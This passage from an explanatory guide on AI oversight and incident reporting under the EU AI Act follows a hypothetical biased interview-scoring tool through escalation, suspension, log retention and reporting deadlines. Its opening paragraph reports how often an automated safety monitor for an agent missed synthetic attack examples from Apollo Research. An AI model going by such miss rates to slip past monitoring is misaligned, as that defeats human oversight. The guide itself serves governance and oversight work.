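The automated check missed 12 percent of the synthetic examples that the safety organisation Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to make the hardest decisions of the day after hours with nothing to approve, a situation very close to Bainbridge's original irony.

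An automated monitor is a good candidate for the first round of checks if the organisation can define an error clearly and has used planted cases to measure how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms. The monitor should also fail in different ways from the system it checks.

The gain for the agency could be large. Suppose a monitor flags 600 of the 10,000 interviews, and these contain 80 of the 100 wrong scores. By Lijo's formula, a person who spends five minutes on each flagged interview would find about 90 percent of those errors, or 72. With another ten hours to sample the unflagged interviews, the work would take 60 hours, compared with 333 for the full review, which caught fewer errors. The formula assumes that any error can be found given enough time, so the real figure would be lower if some errors leave no sign in the recording or transcript.

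People would still have a role under Article 14 of the AI Act. In this arrangement, they would choose the standard of fairness, set the thresholds, decide the flagged cases and approve anything that can't be undone. They would also have to check the monitor. The 9,400 interviews it passed contain only 20 wrong scores, about one in 470, so a reviewer who samples them will see almost only correct scores. The agency most needs planted errors here, to keep the reviewer alert and to find out what the monitor misses.

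## From a worker's observation to a decision inside the organisation

An overseer who spots a problem can often correct one output, but someone else usually has to find the cause or stop the system. Escalation means following a set procedure to pass the observation to a person with more authority or expertise. The AI Act requires deployers to tell the provider and the authorities about certain risks and incidents, but it leaves the internal procedure to each organisation.

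### What the recruiter writes down

Suppose the hiring manager in the interview case is a recruiter who has spent three weeks filling engineering posts. She rates each video before looking at the tool's score. She considered 9 women and 11 men well qualified. The tool scored 7 of those women below 60, but only 2 of the men.

If the low scores had fallen at random among the 20 applicants, a split this unfavourable to women would happen about one time in 80. That is a good reason to report the split, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, because people notice striking patterns and forget ordinary ones. The recruiter shouldn't have to do this calculation or wait for more cases, because the technician has the scores of all applicants and can check them much faster.

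Her report should concentrate on what only she knows:

- What she saw: the applicant numbers, the scores and her own ratings
- When she saw it: the date she first noticed the pattern, and the earliest case she knows of
- What she did: set aside four of the scores and invited those women
- What is still pending: the other three women are on a list of rejections due to go out on Friday
- What she suspects, in a separate field: several of the women mentioned a career break

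*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which compares frameworks for reporting AI incidents, suggests that some details, such as how many users were harmed, may be better left to a follow-up report because they are hard to assess at first. The same is true inside an organisation. If the form requires the number of applicants affected, the recruiter has to guess or delay the report.

### Who receives the report

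The report goes to the compliance officer, who is responsible for the deadline, with a copy to the technician. Staff may also contact the software company's help desk directly, and the company might then fix one score without the employer hearing of the problem. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline staff and developers, which would help the employer learn of such problems.

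An organisation that resolves each case separately can easily miss a pattern. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a municipal system in which complaints end up with the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. A reviewer from a civil society organisation couldn't tell whether the error reports one company shared with another described individual cases or were just technical logs. The study warns that systematic errors could therefore go unnoticed and uncorrected. The researchers identified this possible failure by mapping the system and did not show that it had happened.

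The recruiter's manager could make the same mistake by raising seven scores and closing the case. Women whose interviews were handled by other recruiters would keep their low scores.

### Sorting the report and setting a deadline

The compliance officer first decides what kind of event the report describes. The recruiter doesn't have to choose a category herself.

| Category | Meaning | In the hiring case |
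|---|---|---|
| Error | One wrong output or action, with no sign of a pattern | A noisy recording costs one applicant five points |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The recruiter rescues a qualified woman from the rejection list |
| Hazard | A condition that could cause harm | The tool deducts points for career breaks |
| Possible serious incident | Signs that the system led to one of the four kinds of grave harm listed in the AI Act | The employer has rejected qualified women because of the deduction |

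A hiring tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, because a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights is one of the four kinds of harm that qualify.

The recruiter's report describes a near miss for the four women she invited and a possible hazard for all the others. The compliance officer should file it under the more serious category and reclassify it if new facts emerge.

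A severity level then determines how quickly people must act. The AI Act sets no scale for internal reports, so the one below is an example that fits the role sheet for the interview tool.

| Level | When it applies | First reply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single error that someone has corrected | 3 working days | The technician reviews all level 1 reports every Monday |
| 2 | A near miss, or a hazard with no sign of harm so far | 1 working day | The technician looks for a pattern within 3 working days |
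| 3 | Signs that the tool disadvantages a group, or that someone has lost a chance the employer can still restore | Same day | Staff hold the affected decisions, save the logs and decide whether to stop the tool that day; compliance judges the case within 5 working days |
| 4 | A possible serious incident, or harm that is continuing or irreversible | 1 hour | Staff stop the tool, save the logs and tell the accountable executive at once; compliance prepares the outside reports |

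The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire, suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb for responding to concerns, based on the deadline for reporting data breaches. Hiring needs shorter limits at the upper levels, since a batch of rejections can go out at any time.

If the compliance officer can't decide between two levels, the higher one applies until someone records a reason to lower it. Three level 1 reports of the same kind within 30 days count as a level 2 report. If reports of that kind normally arrive once every two months, unrelated reports would trigger this rule by chance in only about one month in 70.

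The second rule addresses the problem that frameworks miss harm that accumulates over many small cases when they assess each incident individually. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they tested eight escalation criteria on ten real and constructed incidents. They identify designs that lead to it in current frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Ten incidents are enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to show how often it matters.

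Gomez and colleagues propose handling continuing problems with an approach from financial services, in which an organisation sets a tolerance in advance and monitors whether it stays within it. The technician's three-point threshold for language groups already works this way. But Gomez and colleagues also note that a trigger depends on definitions and data. If the employer doesn't record applicants' sex, it can't tell when women's scores cross a threshold, and the recruiter's observation may be the only warning.

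### Who may suspend the tool

The recruiter's report is level 3. She asks on Monday morning for the tool to be stopped, and under the role sheet the technician or the compliance officer must answer her that day. Either of them can stop the tool alone. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that organisations document who evaluates complaints and to what extent a complaint can force a shutdown. Otherwise, staff may not know whether anyone has to respond when they ask for a stop.

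On Monday, the compliance officer holds Friday's rejections but lets the scoring continue. By Wednesday, the technician has compared 240 women with 360 men and found that the women scored four points lower on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 700 comparisons.

The women could still have given weaker interviews, so two recruiters rate a sample of the videos without seeing the tool's scores. Among applicants the recruiters rate equally, the tool gives lower scores to those who mentioned a career break, most of whom are women. The technician also finds that the employer rejected some of these women last month. The case is now level 4, and the technician stops the tool.

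The employer would now have to do more than hold the emails. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" requires less than proof, so the employer can't wait for the provider to confirm the cause. A strict regulator might argue that the recruiter's figures already met this standard on Monday.

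The duty falls on the employer as an organisation, and the Act doesn't specify which employee takes the decision. If only one director could stop the tool, the employer might break the rule because that director was on holiday.

Stopping the tool also requires another way to do the work. If 40 applications arrive each day and a recruiter needs 20 minutes to assess one without a score, the employer needs about 13 hours of recruiters' time a day. An employer that hasn't planned for this will be tempted to keep the tool running. NIST's playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework recommends backup arrangements, thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, and criteria for putting it back into use.

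The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, advises organisations to deal with the immediate damage first, then pause operations, bring in temporary alternatives, and begin documentation and backups. Before restarting, they should test the revised system for the same harm. For the interview tool, that means comparing applicants with and without career breaks. Testing only average accuracy could miss the deduction because it affects relatively few people.

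### Saving the logs

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short for hiring. If the tool began to penalise career breaks in January and the recruiter noticed in September, an employer that deletes logs after six months would have lost those from January and February. It couldn't identify all the women it should contact. A longer standard period would help, but the employer would also have to store more personal data about people it never hired.

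The employer can reduce this conflict by exempting relevant records from routine deletion as soon as a report reaches level 3. The technician copies the records to a restricted folder, and the compliance officer sets a date to review whether the employer still needs them. NIST's playbook likewise recommends preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review.

The automatic logs may not contain everything that investigators need. A log might show that applicant 412 scored 54, but not which transcript produced the score or what the recruiter saw on the screen. The employer should also save:

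- the recording, the transcript and the recruiter's own rating
- the version of the software and the settings in use that day
- any overrides, and the times when invitations and rejections went out

If the software runs on the provider's servers, the employer may control few of these records, so its contract should require the provider to preserve them on request, including the old version of the model. Otherwise, an update that fixes the fault could also make it impossible to reproduce.

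### Telling workers about the tool and the outcome

People can report a problem with an AI system only if they know the organisation uses it. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people, including outside applicants, when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties, like the rest of Article 26, will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

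The employer only has to notify workers that they will be subject to the system. An employee who applies for an internal promotion through the interview tool would receive this notice, but a recruiter who only reads other people's scores might not count as affected. It makes sense to inform both groups and to include the address for reporting problems in the same notice.

The recruiter also needs to hear what happened to her report. The UK government's questionnaire describes a transparent procedure as one that tells people how the organisation will handle their report, when it has finished, and which outcomes resulted directly from the report. In her case, this could take four short messages:

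- Monday: the compliance officer has received the report and held Friday's rejections.
- Wednesday: the technician has confirmed a gap and stopped the tool.
- The following Monday: compliance considers the deduction unfair and has recorded why.
- At the end: the employer has reassessed the rejected women, and the provider has changed the tool.

Privacy rules may prevent the employer from telling the worker what happened to individual applicants, but it can still explain its decision. If compliance finds no unfairness, the worker should receive the reasons and the name of someone who can review the case, such as the accountable executive.

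### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST recommend

ISO/IEC 42001, which is intended for users of AI as well as providers (ISO, 2023), includes a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system throughout the system's life cycle (control A.3.3). The standard's guidance recommends a reporting channel that offers confidentiality, anonymity or both, has qualified staff with the power to investigate, and protects people from reprisals.

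*Reporting of concerns*, a guide to the control by the consultancy AvISO, recommends training staff and auditing the process regularly. The standard calls for timely escalation and response but sets no deadline, so two certified employers could have very different deadlines for the same kind of report.

The NIST framework spreads the subject over several provisions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which the agency is revising, includes three that bear directly on the recruiter's report:

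| Provision | What it calls for | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.3 | Practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information | Staff know which problems to report and who receives them |
| Measure 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, with the results feeding into the system's evaluation | The technician adds a comparison of men and women to the Monday check |
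| Manage 4.3 | Telling relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documenting the response | The employer contacts the women it wrongly rejected |

*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the US privacy group EPIC, lists under Manage 4.3 a database of errors and incidents that records the date, number of reports, severity and response. Counting the reports is useful because when five recruiters notice the same problem, their reports add weight to one entry instead of creating five that each look minor.

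In a table that matches the two frameworks, NIST pairs ISO's control on reporting concerns with Manage 2.2, which is about sustaining the value of AI systems in use. The row for Govern 4.3 lists ISO controls on external reporting and communicating incidents, but not the one on staff concerns. An employer that follows both frameworks could still leave out the channel the recruiter needs if it built its incident procedure from that row alone.

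### Why staff stay silent

Little is known about how often people notice a fault in an AI system at work and keep quiet. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) observes that researchers have studied barriers to reporting in cybersecurity and medicine but have done little work on those specific to AI. The paper itself discusses why organisations may keep quiet, either because the rules are unclear or they fear liability.

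Staff may fear blame if they report a problem. The recruiter may have accepted the tool's scores for months before she noticed the pattern, and her report would draw attention to that. A rule that protects people who make honest mistakes, like aviation's just culture, would make reporting less risky for her if her manager follows it.

Output targets are a more ordinary obstacle to reporting. A recruiter who has to complete 60 assessments in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so a 15-minute form takes almost as long as two assessments. The employer could count reporting time towards the target, or accept a first report with only an applicant number and one sentence.

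Unclear categories are a particular problem with AI because a wrong score can look like a difference of opinion. The recruiter might doubt that seven low scores count as an "incident", especially if the word makes her think of a system crash. The form could instead ask whether anything about the scores surprised her.

*Effective Speak-Up Arrangements* (Vandekerckhove, 2016) examined speak-up arrangements from the viewpoint of the people who develop, run and oversee them. Effective arrangements combined several channels, built trust over time, and had consistent systems for recording concerns and following them up. Follow-up matters because a recruiter whose last report went unanswered may see little point in writing another. Anonymous reports were harder to respond to. An employer can make this easier by giving anonymous reporters a case number, which they can use to read replies and answer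 questions.

The employer can also estimate how much its staff leave unreported. Suppose second looks confirm 60 wrong scores a month that recruiters had already set aside, but the incident log contains only two reports. The recruiters are evidently finding and correcting errors without reporting them, so more training in spotting errors would help little.

### Legal protection for people who report

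Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The protection has applied since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch's overview for the Future of Life Institute explains that it covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, among others.

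An employer may not dismiss, demote, transfer or otherwise penalise someone for a protected report. If it takes such a step after a report, it has to prove that the step was unrelated to the report. A person who turns out to be wrong about the breach is still protected, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and that the breach was covered by the Directive.

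Organisations with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up and give feedback within three months. People can also go to a national authority without first reporting internally. Koivula and Koch describe going to the press as a last resort, which the Directive protects only under certain conditions, such as when earlier reports have failed or there is imminent danger to the public.

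The recruiter's protection is less certain than this suggests. Her employer's duties under Article 26 don't begin until December 2027, so an earlier report that nobody oversees the tool might not concern a breach of the Act. The areas that Koivula and Koch list also don't include sex discrimination at work, though some national laws cover more than the Directive requires. Until the Article 26 duties apply, she might have a stronger claim if her report also concerned the misuse of applicants' personal data, since the Directive already covers data protection.

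National laws also vary in other ways. A 2024 Commission report found that several member states needed to improve the scope of their laws and their protection against retaliation. An employer could reduce this uncertainty by promising the same protection to anyone who reports a problem with an AI system in good faith, whatever law the problem might break.

The EU's AI Office also runs an online whistleblower tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But the tool covers providers of general-purpose models, and providers and deployers whose AI systems the Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. A recruiter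 at an ordinary company would usually have to contact a national authority instead.

### No mention of AI in the veterans' hospitals' safety reports

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public hospital network where staff have long had a system for reporting errors and near misses. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians use two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It found that the reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched the system and found no mention of AI.

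Staff were using the tools and had shared 135 prompts in an internal application. The inspectors classed 79 of these as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools in patient care.

The search can't show how many AI errors occurred, but the inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5 percent. If uncorrected, 44 percent of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If those rates apply per sentence, a thousand uncorrected notes of 20 sentences each would contain about 130 such fabrications. VA's tools may make fewer errors, and clinicians will correct some. Even so, it seems more likely that the reporting system missed AI errors than that none occurred.

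Part of the problem was that the form had no category for AI, and a patient safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient without identifying the tool's role. In 2025, VA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, because the two health systems share the platform. No formal decision followed.

The people who introduced the tools had also not coordinated with the patient safety centre. In a January memorandum, VA OIG (2026) had already warned that there was no formal mechanism to identify and track the risks of generative AI. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the individual user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

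VA therefore did not class the chat tools as high-impact under the federal memorandum M-25-21. It gave that classification to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and applied safeguards including testing and monitoring. The inspectors objected that most of the shared clinical prompts had a similar function to Ambient AI Scribe.

After the January warning, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee and began planning an AI category for the reporting system and a campaign to encourage reports. VA accepted the June review's three recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027.

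The new category will help only when staff know that AI played a part. VA OIG found that VA had no way to identify which records its staff had created with AI. A nurse who finds a false statement in a patient's notes may still report it as a colleague's mistake.

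## Reporting to the provider and the authorities

An employer can stop using a faulty hiring tool, but only the provider can correct it for every customer, and only a regulator can order the provider to do so. The provider and the regulator depend on deployers for much of what they know about the tool in use. The AI Act therefore requires deployers to report some of what their overseers find. It also requires providers to report the most serious cases to a public authority within days.

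### What a deployer must report, and to whom

Article 26(5), in the text published by the European Commission, distinguishes three situations:

| What the employer knows | Whom it must tell | How soon | Must it stop using the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information about how the tool performs | The provider, where relevant | No set time | No |
| Reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
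| A serious incident has happened | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | Yes, if the tool may still present a risk |

Ordinary performance information includes changes that have not harmed anyone. If the share of misheard words in noisy recordings rose from 4 to 7 percent after an update, the technician would tell the software company. The words "where relevant" leave the employer to judge what is worth sending.

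For suspected risks, the Act uses the definition in Article 79(1), which comes from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. A system presents a risk if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The employer doesn't have to know of anyone who has been harmed. But the duty covers only risks that arise when the employer follows the instructions for use. An employer that ran the interview tool on recorded phone calls, against the instructions, would already be breaking Article 26 and should stop for that reason.

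After a serious incident, the employer has to tell the provider before anyone else, including the importer (the company that brought a non-EU provider's system onto the EU market) and any distributor (another company that resells it). The Act does not repeat the duty to suspend use for serious incidents. This rarely matters, because an employer whose tool has just caused serious harm in normal use will usually have reason to suspect a continuing risk, so the duty will apply anyway.

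### Four harms that make an incident serious

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Companies had widely criticised the vague terms in this definition, according to DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which went out for consultation in September 2025, suggests how to interpret them.

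- Death, or serious harm to a person's health. Under the draft, an injury or illness that requires a hospital stay can be enough, as can a psychological illness that impairs everyday life.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The draft's examples include patient records that nobody can restore and a substation that would take years to replace.
- A breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination in hiring.
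- Serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the draft requires damage that makes it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price.

A day-long power cut that left no permanent damage would therefore not count as infrastructure disruption, however many homes lost power. It would still be a serious incident if somebody died.

The AI system doesn't have to cause the harm alone. Under the draft, an incident is a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have. This applies even if a person made the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the interview tool, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

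### How quickly the provider must report

The formal report to the authority is the provider's job. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives three time limits:

| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report | When the provider must report sooner |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | As soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely |
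| Death of a person | 10 days | As soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused the death |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Immediately |

A provider that finds a likely link on the fourth day can't wait until the fifteenth to report it. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The Commission's draft recommends this when infrastructure is damaged and nobody can tell within two days whether the damage is permanent.

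A widespread infringement is a breach of EU rules protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across borders. Either it affects people in at least two member states besides the one where it began or where the responsible company is based, or the same company is committing it in at least three member states at once. Under the draft, the two-day reporting limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

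A biased hiring tool could meet this definition, since providers often sell the same software in several countries. The draft describes collective interests as legally protected interests shared by a group of people, which could include women's interest in fair hiring, but its examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, so this reading is open to dispute. An employer that sees only its own applicants can't tell whether the provider has two days or fifteen to report the problem.

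The provider reports to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If it doesn't know the exact location, under the draft it reports to the authority where the deployer has its place of business. Since July 2026 some providers have to report to the EU's AI Office instead, including most that build a system on their own general-purpose model. The EU's amending regulation gives the Office no general power over those providers' customers, so an ordinary employer would presumably still contact its national authority about the same incident. The most capable general-purpose models have separate incident rules.

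### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission interprets this in its draft as replying to them within 24 hours.

During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft applies this rule to updating the software or changing the configuration of the parts involved, overwriting training data, editing logs and disabling monitoring tools.

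A software company will want to fix the fault right away, which could conflict with this rule. If it removed the deduction for career breaks immediately, investigators might never be able to reproduce the original scores, but if it waited for weeks, other customers would keep rejecting people. Article 73 requires the company to inform the authority, not to get its permission, so the delay can be short. The company can save a working copy of the old version, tell the authority what it plans to change and then release the correction.

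The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the 2019 market surveillance regulation. For a serious risk, these can include a recall or a ban on sales. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts, and tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the case concerns those rights. Article 73 doesn't specify whether an incomplete first report starts the seven days. If an incomplete report does, the authority may have to act on provisional facts.

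### From discovery to final report

Suppose the case of the deduction for career breaks happens in March 2028, with a version of the interview tool that the provider released that January. The dates below are illustrative, but the time limits come from Article 73 and the Commission's draft.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The recruiter reports the pattern, and compliance holds the pending rejections | The employer's own procedure |
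| Wednesday 8 March, 3 p.m. | The technician stops the tool after finding that the deduction led to the rejection of qualified women; the employer phones and emails the provider | Suspend use; tell the provider first |
| Wednesday 8 March, 5 p.m. | The employer informs the distributor and the national authority | "Immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours |
| Thursday 9 March, 11 a.m. | The provider replies | If it had stayed silent until 3 p.m., its duties would have passed to the employer |
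| Tuesday 14 March | The provider reproduces the deduction on a copy of the tool and sends the authority an incomplete report | Report as soon as a link is reasonably likely, and by 23 March at the latest |
| Thursday 16 March | The provider tells the authority about its planned update and confirms that it has saved the old version | Inform the authority before altering the system |
| Monday 20 March | The provider removes the deduction for all customers and tells them which scores it affected | Corrective action |
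| Tuesday 21 March | The authority's seven days end | Appropriate measures |
| Thursday 20 April | The provider sends the complete report | No fixed deadline |

The Commission published a draft reporting template with the guidance. The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025). The provider would know most of that information, but would need the employer's records to describe what happened to applicants.

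The rule for providers that don't reply could cause problems at weekends. If the employer wrote to a help desk at 5 p.m. on a Friday and got no answer, it would take on the provider's duties at 5 p.m. on Saturday. It is unclear from the draft whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer. A contract that names an incident contact, with a phone number that is answered at night, would avoid the problem.

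An employer that takes over these duties can report to the authority, save its own evidence and stop using the tool, but it can't examine the provider's model or correct the tool for other customers. The Act applies Article 73 to deployers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), which presumably excuses them from what they can't do.

### When the reporting duties take effect

The European Commission originally expected providers to start reporting in August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The July 2026 amendments then postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 113 delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 26, so the deployer's duties to report and suspend use will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

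Articles 72 and 73, on the provider's monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX. The amendments' list of postponed provisions doesn't include them, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Formally, both articles are already in force.

In practice, these provisions apply to almost nothing yet, because both concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111(2) also exempts older systems from the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III, unless their design changes significantly. An interview tool on sale today therefore falls outside Article 73, even if a regulator thinks the classification rules already apply to reporting.

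For hiring tools, the practical start date is therefore also December 2027. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, which suggests that lawmakers expected providers to need them only from December. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, similarly describes the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028.

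Once the duties apply, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The article also quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects regulators to issue more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

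The incident guidance still seems to be a draft. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a consultation version, eight weeks late. Comments closed on 7 November 2025, and the final version was supposed to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a round-up from August 2026, starts with a list of new guidelines on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but the list includes none on incidents.

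Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published one guide on monitoring plans and another on reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. An employer can base its procedure on the Commission's 24-hour limits but should expect some details to change. Even final guidance would not bind the courts.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Under Article 73, the 15 days start when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean as soon as either of them knows, or it could mean that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has taken over the duties of a provider that does not respond.

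Suppose the employer discovered the incident on 8 March but didn't tell the provider until 20 March. The provider has until 23 March to report if the employer's knowledge counts, or until 4 April if only its own does. The Commission's draft doesn't settle whose knowledge counts, because it mostly refers to the provider's awareness but its paragraph on infrastructure refers to "provider/deployer".

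The two-day limit for widespread infringements makes this harder. Suppose the provider in the dated example checks its other customers on 14 March and finds the same deduction in three countries. If that makes the case a widespread infringement, the two days, counted from the original discovery, ended on 10 March, before the provider could have known that the shorter limit applied. Counting from 14 March would be fairer, but Article 73 refers to awareness of "that incident", not of its scale.

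The same question arises inside the employer. The recruiter saw the pattern on 6 March, and the technician confirmed the harm on 8 March. The later date seems better, because a pattern of low scores is not yet an identified serious incident. But if the recruiter's report had gone unread for three weeks, a regulator might reasonably treat the employer as aware from the day it was sent. An employer that records the time of each step can at least show that it didn't delay.

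### Mistakes by the people who use the system

The Commission's draft would leave out incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". This is probably the most consequential sentence in the document for oversight, because when a hiring manager accepts a bad score, the provider can argue that the manager made the mistake and that there is nothing to report.

That argument should fail in most cases. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so a provider can hardly call it unexpected. The draft counts a physician's wrong diagnosis as an indirect result of the AI system if the system's incorrect analysis of a scan led to it. A manager who trusted an incorrect interview score is in much the same position.

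The exclusion makes more sense for conduct that no provider could foresee, such as a recruiter typing in invented scores. The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the instructions tell managers to play the recording whenever the tool warns of poor sound, but the warning is small and grey, and most managers miss it. The provider could blame the managers for not following the instructions, or accept that its design made the mistake likely.

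EU medical device law deals with this more directly because its definition of an incident includes errors in use due to ergonomic features, as the draft guidance notes. A badly placed warning is therefore part of the problem to report. The AI Act's definition doesn't mention such errors. If the final guidance keeps the exclusion, adding similar wording would help, because otherwise a provider may never tell the authority about the mistakes that reveal a poor interface.

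### How many people must a breach affect?

Under the Act, harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment must be serious to be reportable, but a breach of obligations intended to protect fundamental rights is enough. The Commission's draft interprets the second condition as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale".

The Commission wants to keep the authorities from receiving many reports that need no action. This worry is reasonable, since an unfair decision about one applicant can breach discrimination law. But the size requirement doesn't appear in the Act, and a court might reject it.

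It could also stop anyone from discovering how large a problem is. Suppose the interview tool has fifty customers, and each wrongly rejects six women because of career breaks. An employer that considers only its own six cases may decide that the problem isn't on a large scale. If all fifty decide the same, 300 wrongful rejections go unreported.

The duty to report a suspected risk partly closes this gap. It has no minimum scale and covers risks to fundamental rights, so each employer would still have to inform the provider and the authority and suspend the tool. The employer should therefore not spend long debating whether six cases are enough. The provider can add up the cases, so it is better placed to decide whether they amount to a serious incident.

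Rejected applicants can also complain to the authority under Article 85. The AI Office has an online tool for complaints about systems under its authority. Help Net Security reports that complainants have to identify themselves, and that the Office can forward a complaint to a national authority. But an applicant will rarely know that the tool deducted points for her career break, so complaints are a weak substitute for reports from overseers.

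### Harm from several systems at once

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft has another weakness, because it assumes a single system and a single event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without any explicit agreement. They say the guidance should recognise unexpected behaviour arising from interactions between systems, and cumulative harms from several events.

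The draft's test of causation does not clearly cover harm that either of two systems would have caused alone. Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen CVs and another for interviews, and both mark applicants down for career breaks. If either tool alone would have rejected an applicant, both caused her rejection, yet each provider can argue that she would have been rejected without its product. The draft's reference to harm "in its concrete form" might answer that argument, but the draft gives no example with two systems.

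Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, as part of their monitoring, so a provider may have to study a problem that it could argue it doesn't have to report.

### Overlapping duties to report

Some incidents fall under several EU laws. Article 73 shortens the list of reportable harms if the provider of a system on the Act's list already has equivalent duties under another law. That provider then reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The Commission's draft applies this to several laws:

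| Other EU rules | What they require | What remains reportable under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Notice within 24 hours of incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services | Breaches of fundamental rights |
| NIS2, on cybersecurity | A warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification | Breaches of fundamental rights |
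| DORA, on banks' and insurers' IT | Reports of major IT incidents | Breaches of fundamental rights, for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance |
| Medical device rules | Reports of serious incidents with devices | Breaches of fundamental rights |
| GDPR, on personal data | Notice of a personal data breach, normally within 72 hours | All four harms |
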